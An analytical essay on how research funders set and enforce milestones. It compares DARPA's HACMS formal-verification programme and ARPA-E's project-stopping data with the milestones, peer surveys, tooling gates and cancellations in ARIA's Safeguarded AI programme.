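DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used formal verification to protect vehicles from hacking. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is an insider account, as Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA. The programme had three 18-month phases, which together lasted about as long as a manager's whole term.

DARPA first measured how vulnerable the vehicles were to hacking. It gave a Red Team of professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle and all its source code and documents, and they found serious flaws in every one. The hackers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

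**Phase 1.** Researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new programming language that rules out common kinds of error. They proved three things about the result:

- The software is memory safe, so attacks that read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory do not work.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually affect its motors. An enemy can still jam the radio so that no message arrives.

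The team handed over the vehicle after 16 months, with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. It kept nearly all of its original functions, but only about 80% of its satellite navigation. The Red Team had another six weeks to attack it and could not break in.

In Phase 2, the researchers added a second computer running seL4, a small operating-system core that had been mathematically proved correct. seL4 kept the critical software separate from an unverified camera program. DARPA then made the test much harder by giving the Red Team full control of the camera's side of the computer. The team destroyed the camera program in mid-flight but could not break out of that side or disturb the flight. The researchers also put the technology into a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two people. It flew 18 months ahead of plan, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

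In Phase 3, the researchers added verified software that keeps a vehicle inside a set area whatever its other programs do. In the final demonstration, neither malicious software loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave that area. DARPA also began to study how to use the tools in military systems such as ground robots and satellites.

Fisher and colleagues do not give the programme's budget, but they report the labour behind two of its foundations. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core, spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of code, 11 proving it correct and nine improving their tools. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines. CompCert, a verified compiler, which translates programs into instructions a machine can run, took three person-years. It is easy to state what a correct compiler does, but stating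 what makes an operating-system core correct takes a long specification.

Researchers in Australia and France had built the seL4 microkernel and the CompCert compiler before HACMS began, and the existence of both was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. DARPA therefore already had a good answer to Heilmeier's third question, which covers what is new in an approach and why it should succeed. The most uncertain mathematics was done, and the programme had to find out how much of it could be applied in a real vehicle. HACMS is a good model for developing a theory that works, but it is much less useful as a guide to funding the search for one.

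### Why was the Red Team a good gate?

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, provided that its assumptions hold. In 2011, another group tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, all of them in an unverified part or in its model of the hardware. The group found none in the verified part, even after about six years of computing time. A Red Team attacks the vehicle and can ignore the specification, so it can look for problems that a proof does not cover.

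This tests both whether the work is good and whether it is relevant, the two questions Open Philanthropy asked about MIRI. If the researchers had proved an irrelevant property, the hackers would still have got in.

The first round of attacks also made the later ones informative. Suppose a vehicle has a 50% chance of being secure, and the Red Team would break into 90% of insecure vehicles in six weeks. If the team fails, the chance that the vehicle is secure rises to 91%. If the team would break into only 40% of insecure vehicles, that chance would rise to just 63%. DARPA had reason to believe the higher figure, because this team had broken into every vehicle at the start. Open Philanthropy had no such check on its reviewers in 2016, because nobody had tested them on theoretical work whose value was already known.

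The Red Team checked that each vehicle still did its job, so the researchers could not pass by making one that was secure but useless. The test excluded physical and hardware attacks, and the Red Team's failure to break in over six weeks does not prove that no attack exists. HACMS also passed every phase, so it cannot show what DARPA would have done after a failure.

A theorist has no vehicle to hand over for testing. A funder could instead pay mathematicians to look for counterexamples to a proposed definition. They might show that the definition fails to do what its author claims, but their search cannot show whether anyone needs it.

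### How often do managers stop projects?

DARPA has given outside researchers very little access to its records, so the best figures come from ARPA-E. In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study when managers end a project or change its budget or timetable. The National Academies drew on an earlier working paper by Goldstein and Kearney, which covered ARPA-E's first six years.

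Of 440 completed projects, 25 (about 6%) had ended early. ARPA-E's acting director gave a similar figure in 2014, 18 out of 362, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. Managers changed projects far more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects gained or lost a milestone, and the true share of changed projects is probably higher because the database did not record changes to an existing milestone's target or date. On average, projects gained $0.2 million in funding and half a year in length.

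Every quarter, managers rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. About 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The next table shows how the ratings changed from quarter to quarter.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
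| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red rating was the clearest predictor of an early end. All but three of the projects that ended early were red in their last quarter. But managers did not always end red projects, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row. About 39% of projects were red at least once. If two-thirds of those were red again the next quarter, as the table suggests, a rule of ending projects after two consecutive red quarters would have ended roughly a quarter of all projects, more than four times as many as the managers did. The National Academies defend this leniency, arguing that a project can fall behind for temporary reasons, such as the lead scientist's illness.

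Goldstein and Kearney found that managers adjusted projects more in response to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce early outputs, such as papers or patents, than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests that managers mostly cut the weaker projects, although the cuts may have partly caused the lower output. The number of false stops is unknown because nobody continued the stopped projects to see whether they would have succeeded.

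Stopping early may also be rare because it saves little. The average award was $2.3 million, and projects usually ran for two to three years. Ending one with a year to go would save about $0.9 million, and the manager would lose whatever the last year might have produced. Most projects stop when their awards run out. The manager leaves, the programme ends, and any further work needs a new case for funding. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI also had end dates, but Open Philanthropy made the last two without publishing a new case.

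About 70% of ARPA-E's projects changed manager at least once, and they were no more or less likely to end early than projects that kept the same manager. This gives no sign that managers protect the projects they chose, or that their successors are readier to end them. However, only 25 projects ended early, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

How strictly DARPA manages its projects has varied over time. Azoulay and colleagues write that in the 1960s and 1990s it tended to back the right people and set broad topics, while Heilmeier and Tony Tether, director from 2001, relied more on milestones and go/no-go reviews. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers fell by half. He also moved the agency towards military applications, so the reviews may not have caused the fall.

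### Where does the model fit?

According to Azoulay and colleagues, the DARPA model suits research that meets three conditions: it has a practical mission with measurable goals and sub-goals; the technology exists but is largely unexplored, so extra effort could improve it quickly; and some obstacle keeps private firms from developing it on their own. Azoulay and colleagues consider the model inappropriate for basic research. They doubt it would suit even the US government's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain.

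Agent foundations clearly meets the last condition, since no company earns money from a theory of ideal reasoning. It has a mission but no measurable sub-goals and no early version of the technology to improve. Formal verification of AI systems fits the model better, which helps explain why ARIA could adopt it for Safeguarded AI.

DARPA's recent mathematical programmes are only apparent exceptions, because they depend on tests with known answers. The expMath testers know which lemma they removed, the AI Quantified teams can run the AI model and see its score, and the first MATHBAC test uses a law that scientists have already found. Only MATHBAC's search for new principles clearly lacks a known answer, and there DARPA has to rely on its testers' judgement. Nobody has a known answer to test against when the question is what it means for a machine to accept correction.

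DARPA has also taken on mathematical problems without known answers. In 2007 it published 23 Mathematical Challenges, which included settling famous problems such as the Hodge conjecture, developing a mathematics of the brain, and finding the fundamental laws of biology. A conjecture has a clear final test, because a proof is either right or wrong, but it has no obvious intermediate test. A manager who leaves after five years may never see a proof or any reliable sign that one is coming. A mathematics of the brain lacks even a clear final test, for the same reason that the BRAIN Initiative fits the model badly.

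Strict gates can stop research that would later succeed, as happened to some extent in reverse with formal verification, which survived because it had other funders. Fisher and colleagues write that for decades the field promised software without exploitable bugs and could not deliver it. If a manager had set HACMS's tests twenty years earlier, every team would have failed, and the manager would have been right to end the programme. Other funders kept paying for the research until faster computers and better tools made seL4 possible. Azoulay and colleagues treat the ARPA model as a complement to more patient funders. Alignment theory has few such funders, so if a programme manager ends a line of work, nobody else may fund it.

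## How did ARIA write milestones for mathematics?

In April 2024 ARIA invited mathematicians to propose their own theorems as conditions of success. It offered about a year of funding and reserved the right to choose who would continue. Ten months later it offered software teams in the same programme longer contracts with a formal gate. The two calls show how ARIA treated mathematics, which is hard to specify, and software, which is easier.

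### What was the theory for?

Safeguarded AI began as a £59 million attempt to show that AI can run something like a power grid with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA wanted a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write down:

- a *world model*, which describes the parts of reality that matter for a task, including what is uncertain about them
- a *specification*, which sets out the acceptable outcomes
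- a *proof certificate*, an argument that a computer can check quickly, showing that a controller (the program that runs the system) meets the specification.

People seldom know the exact odds of a pump failing or a cable overheating, so a description should cover a whole class 𝓜 of probabilistic models. A controller is correct if

P_M(harm) ≤ ε for every model M in 𝓜,

where ε is a level of risk that society accepts. If the real grid behaves like none of the models in the class, a controller can meet its specification and still cause a blackout.

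ARIA started with the theory because most of the programme depended on whether that work made progress. It set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year, about 6% of the programme's budget. Roberts and Weitzman's analysis supports this order, which puts the most informative stage first.

However, ARIA did not wait for the answer. According to *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), ARIA moved the applications call from last to second, so that teams with practical problems could tell the theorists early what they needed. It opened the £14.2 million tooling call in February 2025, a month before it planned to decide on the second phase of theory. It could still have withheld the tooling money, because it did not sign the contracts until that summer. Overlapping the stages saves time, which matters if the results have a deadline. At the 15% hazard rate used earlier, a year's wait would reduce their value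 by 14%. But ARIA did not define "traction" in its theory call, so no outcome in March 2025 would have obliged it to stop the rest of the programme.

### Asking for theorems

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards, or about £220,000 to £350,000 each if it spent the full sum. Each team had to choose a problem that was "plausibly critical", which meant that the best plan for building the language might well require a solution to it. Nobody had to have that plan. Applicants had to:

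- define the problem by several formal criteria of a kind that someone could encode in a proof assistant such as Lean 4, probably alongside informal ones
- identify which criteria earlier work failed to meet
- explain how the project differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money
- compare two or three possible approaches.

They also had to name specific success conditions. ARIA's example was proving three properties of a construction.

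An invented case shows what this could look like. Suppose a team wants to combine probability with plain ignorance. ARIA suggested a starting point, convex sets of probability distributions, which let a model put a pump's failure rate "between 1% and 3%" without choosing a number. The team might promise a construction with these properties:

1. A model with exact odds gives the same answers as ordinary probability theory.
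2. When engineers join several models together, the way they group them makes no difference.
3. Upper limits on the risk of the parts give an upper limit for the whole. If one pump fails at most 3% of the time and another at most 5%, the chance that either fails is at most 8%, however the failures are related.

A proof assistant could check each of these requirements. Having several helps rule out useless languages. For example, a language in which every answer was "between 0% and 100%" would never understate a risk, and grouping would make no difference to its answers, but it would fail the requirement to agree with ordinary probability theory.

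These terms are far more exact than MIRI's "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". A team that has stated its criteria formally cannot argue later about whether it met them. But there may be no need for a construction with those properties, and Lean cannot check whether there is.

ARIA also published a long wish list for the finished language. It should describe systems as different as differential equations and Petri nets (diagrams of how items move through a process), and handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. ARIA worded most items as things the language "could" or "should" do, and asked it to cover many of the listed kinds of system, "if not all". This flexibility was wise, because researchers on logical uncertainty had found that some of the properties they wanted were incompatible. But because the list set no minimum, a funder could not use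 it to decide that the finished language had failed.

### What if the date passes?

Each team also had to give a time frame in which it expected to resolve its question "if the answer is positive". The condition is needed because a false statement can't be proved. A missed date is therefore some evidence that the statement is false, and the strength of that evidence depends on how confident the team was of finishing on time if the statement was true. Suppose a team thinks its statement is 60% likely to be true and, if so, expects an 80% chance of proving it by the date. If the date passes with no proof, the chance that the statement is true falls to 23%. If the team had expected only a 50% chance of finishing on time, it would fall to 43%. ARIA did not ask for these probabilities, so a missed date could imply either figure.

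ARIA foresaw that a problem might turn out to be badly stated or intractable. In that case, the team had to discuss any change of direction with the Programme Director, and probably with other teams. This gives a project an accepted way to restate its question. ARIA did not ask when a negative answer might come or say how it would score one, but a refutation would presumably follow the same route, as grounds for proposing a new problem.

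ARIA did not require a new problem to come with new criteria and a new date, so a team that restated its question every six months might never miss a target. ARIA relied on the judgement of the Programme Director, David Dalrymple, to prevent this. Because he had designed the programme, he was well placed to judge whether a new question was an improvement or an excuse, but less likely to notice if the whole approach was wrong. He has since become the programme's technical adviser. His replacement, Nora Ammann, had helped to run the programme since before it began, so it at least kept the knowledge of what the teams had agreed.

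ARIA was stricter with social scientists. In its October 2024 call for research on how society should govern these systems, ARIA wrote that a team's ability to meet its agreed criteria would determine whether the project succeeded, changed course or ended. In the theory call, ARIA attached no such consequence to a missed criterion. The success conditions were milestones, and the only go/no-go decision was about the second phase.

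### Asking the other teams

ARIA planned to survey all the programme's teams confidentially twice a year to judge whether a theorem mattered. It wanted to know whether other theory teams were using a team's outputs, whether the team was using theirs, how collaborative its peers found it, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about its work. ARIA intended to use the answers to approximate the team's *Shapley value*, its share of the expected value of the whole theory effort. Both the technical goals and the aim of starting a lasting research community counted towards that value.

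The Shapley value is a way of dividing credit for joint work. Each team's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the project, taken over every possible order in which the teams could join one at a time.

For example, suppose team A is designing a modelling language while B and C try different ways to check proofs in it. The result is worth £10 million if A and at least one of the others succeed, and nothing otherwise. A is certain to succeed, and B and C each have an independent 50% chance. On average, A and B together are therefore worth £5 million, as are A and C, and all three are worth £7.5 million.

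| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | £5m | £2.5m |
| A, C, B | 0 | £2.5m | £5m |
| B, A, C | £5m | 0 | £2.5m |
| B, C, A | £7.5m | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | £5m | £2.5m | 0 |
| C, B, A | £7.5m | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **£4.17m** | **£1.67m** | **£1.67m** |

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit, but a poor guide to when to stop funding a team. Suppose B and C would each cost £2 million to continue. Both have Shapley values below that, so a funder who used the value as a cut-off would end both, losing £7.5 million in expected value to save £4 million. Each is worth keeping, because dropping one would lower the expected value by £2.5 million. The Shapley value can also be too high. Once B has succeeded, C can add nothing, yet C's Shapley value would still be about £0.8 million. To decide whether to keep a team, a funder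 needs to know how much expected value the programme would lose without it, given the teams that remain.

ARIA did not say it would cut off funding at a particular Shapley value. Nobody could calculate one for the real programme, because ARIA lists 22 theory projects and someone would have to estimate the worth of each of their about 4.2 million possible combinations, so the survey could only be a rough substitute.

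Some of its questions are better substitutes than others. If three teams build on a fourth team's definition, they would lose something without it, and they can name the theorem they used. Suppose 60% of useful teams have others building on their work, compared with 10% of the rest. Learning that others build on a team's work then raises the probability that the team is useful from 50% to 86%. A high rating for collaborativeness is weaker evidence. If 80% of useful teams and 60% of pleasant but unhelpful ones get a high rating, it raises the probability only from 50% to 57%.

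The survey could therefore reward agreeableness. The teams were to meet every quarter, and even in a confidential survey it is awkward to give a low rating to a colleague one will soon see again. They also had a reason to be too harsh, since they might soon compete for a smaller amount of funding. A researcher who shows that a popular framework does not work is most at risk of a low rating, because other teams may not count the disproof as an output they have "used", even if it saves them a year of effort. Teams could also adopt another team's framework just to have something to report.

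Still, it was reasonable for ARIA to care about collaboration. It thought part of the problem was that mathematicians who model different kinds of system do not know one another's concepts, and it wanted a single language at the end. Even a brilliant theory would not have helped much if nobody else could connect it to their own. The survey also drew on judges who had spent months with the material, which Open Philanthropy did not have when it reviewed MIRI. But these judges had all accepted money to build the language, so they were unlikely to report that it was unnecessary.

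### Who continued?

ARIA planned to fund the first projects until September 2025 and to decide in March 2025 about a second phase. That phase would run to September 2026 and cost an estimated £1.9 million. Existing teams would have to reapply, and newcomers could apply too. ARIA would also choose one team as lead author of a single reference document, a "dissertation-length" definition of the languages.

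Under this arrangement, a team's funding ends in September unless ARIA makes a new award, so ARIA can stop funding a project without having to prove that it has failed. MIRI, by contrast, never had to compete with newcomers for its renewals on a published timetable.

The decision came early, though. ARIA expected to sign the first contracts by about September 2024, so by March 2025 the mathematicians would have worked for six months and produced perhaps one survey. In the basic stopping model, if sound work succeeds at a rate of 0.25 a year, six months without a result lowers the probability that the work is sound only from 20% to 18%. ARIA would have been choosing mostly on early promise and how well the pieces fitted together.

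ARIA has not publicly explained how it chose. Its project list marks 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed, without reasons or dates. "Closed" may mean that ARIA turned down a proposal for more money, that the team did not make one, or that the work was finished. The list also does not separate the two phases, so some of the 22 may have joined in the second. The seven closures are not comparable with the 6% of ARPA-E projects that ended early, because ARIA's projects may have reached their end dates.

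One of the closed projects, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, was led by Vanessa Kosoy, the co-author of infra-Bayesianism. Judging by its title and leader, it was probably the closest of the 22 to agent foundations. Among the Oxford projects, Alessandro Abate's work on certificates for the behaviour of autonomous systems is active, while Nobuko Yoshida's project is closed. According to the University of Oxford, Yoshida planned to use a new theory of "probabilistic session types" to deal with the uncertain behaviour of autonomous components. Both projects sound relevant to the programme, and their descriptions don't explain why only Abate's is still active.

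Spending records suggest that ARIA backed some theorists heavily. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the agency added £886,268 and 19 months to a grant to the University of Birmingham, and £852,894 and 14 months to one to Topos Research. Both organisations lead active theory projects, but the records do not show which projects the money is for, so it may be for something else. If it is for theory, these two teams received almost as much as ARIA had planned to spend on the whole second phase.

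The reference document was still unfinished in May 2026. In its revised plan that month, ARIA wrote that it aimed "to deliver a reference definition of these languages", much as it had two years earlier, and added a library of results about how models combine to its aims. It did not name a lead author. The document was not yet late, since the second phase had four months left, but ARIA had not said publicly how close it was to finishing.

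A smaller sign of progress was an April 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which ARIA included in its reading list for the revised plan. Its authors, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, lead separate theory projects. Lyapunov functions are certificates that a system is stable, and combining them would let engineers certify a large system from its parts. ARIA's survey was designed to encourage this kind of joint work, but one paper is weak evidence that 22 projects are converging on a single language.

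### A gate for the software

The tooling call of February 2025 had firmer terms. ARIA wanted three to six teams to turn the theory into software, for a total of £14.2 million. Some would spend 27 months on the "backend", which stores models and checks proofs. Others would spend 30 months on interfaces for writing and inspecting them.

ARIA would award the money for the whole period, with a go/no-go decision after 12 months. Backend teams had to show by then that they could work out and define what software for the theorists' language must do. Interface teams had to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. Teams would submit short quarterly reports on progress and costs, and fuller reports for a few major milestones. ARIA wrote that a team's ability to meet milestones would determine whether its project continued, changed course or ended, and that it would close projects with no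 viable way forward.

Here funding continues unless ARIA stops it, so the test at 12 months matters more than the one in the theory call. It could also save more money. If the teams spent evenly, ending all of them at 12 months would save about £8 million, whereas ending all the theory work after its first phase would save £1.9 million.

Neither tooling test has a numerical pass mark, but a team can clearly fail either one. A programmer who tries to build from a list of requirements will soon find what is missing, and a user can tell whether a prototype works.

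The backend test could also reveal problems in the theory. The software teams had to get their requirements from the mathematicians, so if the mathematicians could not agree on a language, nobody could specify what the software should do. Explaining a theory to an engineer who must implement it is a harder test of the theory than a peer survey. ARIA would have to be careful not to blame the engineers for a failure caused by the theory.

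ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists contracts under Safeguarded AI that fit the call:

| Organisation | Signed | Length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsidian Systems | July 2025 | 27 months | £4.0m |
| Ink & Switch | July 2025 | 42 months | £3.2m |
| Hash | July 2025 | 30 months | £3.0m |
| Topos Research UK | September 2025 | 27 months | £1.4m |
| Topos Institute | September 2025 | 27 months | £1.1m |

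The contracts total £12.8 million. The records do not show which part of the programme each contract belongs to, and the Ink & Switch contract is less certain than the others because of its length.

### Did anyone fail it?

If these are the right contracts, the gate was between July and September 2026. ARIA does not appear to have announced a result. There would have been little public record of a team passing, because the team already had a contract for the remaining months.

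ARIA had decided about the tools in general well before then. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that it was cancelling the programme's machine-learning phase and widening the scope of the tooling. ARIA later said it would move the phase's £18 million to the tooling. When Ammann took over, ARIA promised that the contracts, funding and objectives of the theory and tooling teams would not change. In April 2026, nine months into its contract with Ink & Switch, ARIA extended the contract's scope and raised its value by just over half, to £4.9 million. Hash received a larger increase that month, but its contract had previously been worth £0.8 million, so it cannot be the one in the table.

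ARIA may have seen enough good work from Ink & Switch to decide early. But its only public reason for spending more on tools was that AI in general had advanced faster than expected, which is a reason to want the tools whoever builds them. By the time of the gate, stopping would have meant reversing a commitment that ARIA had just enlarged. One team could still have failed, but it is hard to imagine ARIA ending all the tooling work.

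ARIA would probably defend this as good management. Its chair, Matt Clifford, wrote in the *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) that Programme Directors need the freedom to expand successful work quickly, as well as to stop projects and redirect their money. That seems reasonable, but a gate gives outsiders evidence about the work only if the funder publishes its decision and reasons. Without those, the extra money shows that ARIA was confident in the tools, but not that any team had passed its test.

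### Testing the language on someone else's problem

Most of the judges in both calls belonged to the programme. Theorists rated other theorists, and ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from its own teams. The theory call also suggested two measures that could become an outside standard, though ARIA called them speculative. Once the applications teams had produced simplified test problems, ARIA might count how many of them a method could handle, or measure how briefly the language could describe them.

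They were still the call's best idea for testing relevance. A theorist cannot choose how a medicine supply chain works, and a long, awkward description of one would be evidence against the language even if every theorem about the language were true. ARIA had people who could have set such problems. One applications team, led by Hash, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

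ARIA has since turned its applications work towards cybersecurity, where the tests are tougher. Teams in the current call work in eight-week cycles, and a central Red Team attacks each verified system, much as DARPA's did in HACMS. However, existing methods can often verify this kind of software, as they did with seL4 before anyone had a language that mixes physics, probability and ignorance. A secure program would therefore be good evidence for formal verification but weak evidence that the new mathematics was necessary. The hardest test of the theory will be using it on a power grid or a supply chain. ARIA hopes to move on to such systems as the tools mature, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

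## Why did ARIA cancel planned parts of Safeguarded AI?

General-purpose AI models improved faster than ARIA had expected when it designed Safeguarded AI. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research, and a few months later it dropped the second phase of its applications work. It did not say in either case that a team had missed a milestone. Both decisions were premise-based exits, although ARIA had not set them up that way.

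### What was the £18 million for?

The mathematicians and programmers were to build a language and tools for describing systems and checking proofs. The £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, was for AI that could use those tools. According to its April 2025 call, ARIA wanted one organisation to take copies of a leading AI model and train them further to do four things:

- turn what experts know about a system into a mathematical model
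- draw consistent conclusions from that model
- verify that a plan or controller is safe, for example by finding a proof that a simple program can check
- train controllers that perform well and are provably safe, with a more cautious backup in case verification fails.

In the arrangement ARIA called a "gatekeeper", a powerful AI system would stay in a secure facility, and people would use its products only if they came with a guarantee.

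The organisation had to be a British non-profit. It also needed excellent security, because ARIA thought criminals could misuse the same abilities. Applicants could spend up to ten pages on their research and up to 40 on how they would run the organisation. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but anyone else could also enter the main competition.

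The call included one exit condition, a warning that ARIA might fund nobody if no team gave it enough confidence. That condition concerned the quality of the applicants, but the reason ARIA later gave for stopping was unrelated to them.

### How did ARIA decide to stop?

Proposals were due on 1 October 2025. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple said every leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected by that point. He now thought that many of the abilities he wanted the new organisation to develop would soon arrive without it, so a dedicated team was worth much less.

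Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose no one. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. That probably happened shortly before 1 October, about two months before the announcement.

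Although Dalrymple had designed the programme and already expected the competition to end without a winner, he had assumed that he had to see it through. A scheduled decision guarantees that someone will ask whether to continue, but as a side effect it can make people feel that they should not ask sooner.

ARIA could have waited a few weeks and read the proposals. "More likely than not" is consistent with a substantial chance that one of them would have changed Dalrymple's mind, and the applicants had presumably done most of the writing by then. But even an excellent proposal could not have stopped general models from improving.

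But the proposals would have contained some evidence on that point. In its June 2025 call, ARIA had asked each applicant to choose measures of progress and test how well off-the-shelf tools already did on them. Applicants then had to forecast two years of improvement, accounting for both their own work and general progress in AI. These forecasts were the closest thing in the programme to a test of the premise, and ARIA made its decision without comparing them. Applicants had a reason to understate what general models would achieve, so a forecast that still showed those models catching up would have strongly supported cancelling.

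### The second cancellation

ARIA had allocated £5.4 million to a first phase of applications work, in which teams studied what users needed, found data and set benchmarks for physical systems such as energy networks. For the second phase, it planned to narrow the work to two to four areas by July 2026 and to have products or real pilots by the end of 2027. It dropped the call for this phase early in 2026.

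The applications were meant to show that people could get much of the value of advanced AI through a gatekeeper, at far lower risk than through a general chatbot. A gatekeeper would do little for safety if anyone could use the dangerous models directly, so the plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA said rapid progress had falsified that hypothesis.

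That explanation is incomplete, because a company can build a dangerous model and keep it private. Faster progress makes public release more likely but is not the same thing, and ARIA did not name a model whose release had settled the question. The hypothesis was also too vague to test, since almost anything "might not" happen. A testable version would have specified an ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software, what counts as openly available, and a deadline.

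ARIA also lost confidence in a third premise. Its 2024 thesis for the programme included a simple model of rival AI developers deciding whether to cooperate. ARIA argued that they could rationally agree to use advanced AI only with mathematical guarantees if they believed that the safe route would take less than 15 years and would deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. ARIA estimated that developers then expected about 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%.

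ARIA could have turned these figures into a premise test by surveying AI researchers and officials every year and reconsidering the plan if their answers did not change. It does not appear to have published such a survey. In May 2026 it wrote only that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had "become less likely".

### What continued?

The cancellations affected only future awards, so ARIA did not have to end anyone's contract, and it moved the £18 million to tooling.

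Cancelling the award left no one assigned to approve the requirements for the new software in May 2026 or to take over maintenance of the code in autumn 2027. The machine-learning organisation was supposed to do both. ARIA's May 2026 thesis lists maintenance of the tools after the programme among its open questions.

The award was also for the most secretive part of the programme. In 2024 ARIA wanted the machine-learning research done under strict security, with most patentable inventions kept as trade secrets, but it wanted the tools to be open source from the start. With the award cancelled, Dalrymple hoped AI companies would use the open tools to train their next models. This fits his forecast, because secrecy achieves little if the companies will soon have the same abilities anyway. But ARIA originally worried that these abilities would be misused if they spread at all, and training new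 models with the tools could help them spread.

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as Programme Director early in 2026 and wrote the new thesis. It keeps the aim of a common mathematical language but focuses first on cybersecurity, where results come faster and the need has grown. ARIA noted that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, also had experience in cybersecurity, having led HACMS at DARPA.

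In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for this work. It wanted three to six "Blue Teams" to build and verify security software, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one Red Team to attack it. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, but in early December ARIA had still not named the winners, though it said it would do so in the coming months. It had also kept the call open for more Blue Teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as a further deadline. The projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so even the shortest planned project, at ten months, has to start by about the end of January.

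There was little public news about the theory work. The mathematicians were due to deliver a full specification of their language in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the specification as future work, though the page may have been out of date.

### Had ARIA written its premises down?

The 2024 programme thesis names a sceptical claim for each part of Safeguarded AI to challenge. For the machine-learning work, the claim was that AI with provable safety would not be economically competitive. The thesis also lists three open questions: how to get each part started, how the teams should work together, and whether strong enough people would come to Britain for the machine-learning award. None of these questions concerns the pace of AI progress.

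But the award's value depended largely on how quickly general models improved. Suppose a dedicated team needed 12 months to build its system, and each month that system outperformed general models was worth £1 million. The table shows how the value depends on when general models catch up.

| General models catch up after | Team's lead | Value of the lead | Value minus the £18m award |
|---|---|---|---|
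| 48 months | 36 months | £36m | £18m |
| 30 months | 18 months | £18m | 0 |
| 18 months | 6 months | £6m | −£12m |
| 12 months | None | 0 | −£18m |

The team does equally good work in every row. With these invented figures, ARIA could have written in 2024 that it would cancel the award if it came to expect general models to catch up within 30 months. It would then have needed a way to update that expectation, such as testing each new model on a fixed set of modelling and proof problems.

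Another possible trigger, "review the plan if three models in a row beat our forecast", would have been easy to write down and check. Dalrymple was responding to four or five models in a row that had beaten his expectations. If his forecasts had been sound, each model would have had about an even chance of beating them, and five in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. The 3% figure overstates the evidence, because someone who underestimates the trend once will keep being surprised until they revise the forecast.

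Dalrymple cited results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the length of software tasks that these systems can complete. A model can improve quickly at such tasks without becoming good at describing a power grid or proving that a controller is safe.

### What did ARIA lose by noticing informally?

ARIA may have lost some time. Dalrymple said in November 2025 that models had been beating his expectations for 12 months, so the surprises began before ARIA opened the £1 million first phase in April and the main competition in June. A scheduled check in the spring might have prevented both, but it might also have come too early, since two or three surprising models are weaker evidence than five. At most, ARIA spent £1 million on proposals for an award it never made, and other applicants spent their own time.

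The decision also depended on a chance remark. Little would have changed without it, because the competition was about to end anyway, probably without a winner. Relying on chance is riskier in the middle of a three-year contract, when no decision is due and a programme manager who has lost faith in a premise may not tell anyone until the next gate.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much the premise mattered. In 2024, ARIA worried that it might not attract strong enough candidates, and Dalrymple would also have expected to choose no one if the applicants had been weak. ARIA has not said how many teams applied or how strong they seemed. The only reason it gave was the progress of AI, which is plausible and may be the full explanation. But if ARIA had written down a condition in 2024 and published the result in 2025, outsiders could have told the two explanations apart.

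In its 2026 thesis, ARIA says the new plan assumes that AI can greatly speed up formal verification without anyone having to trust the AI blindly. ARIA also asks whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030" and promises to keep monitoring the question. But it does not say what finding would make it change the programme, or what it would then do.

### Was the forecast right?

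When ARIA stopped the competition, AI systems were already good at some kinds of verified programming. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues of 12,504 problems, in which a model must write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. They solved 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the argument. General models still failed at most of the Verus and Lean problems, so Dalrymple was predicting progress that had not yet happened.

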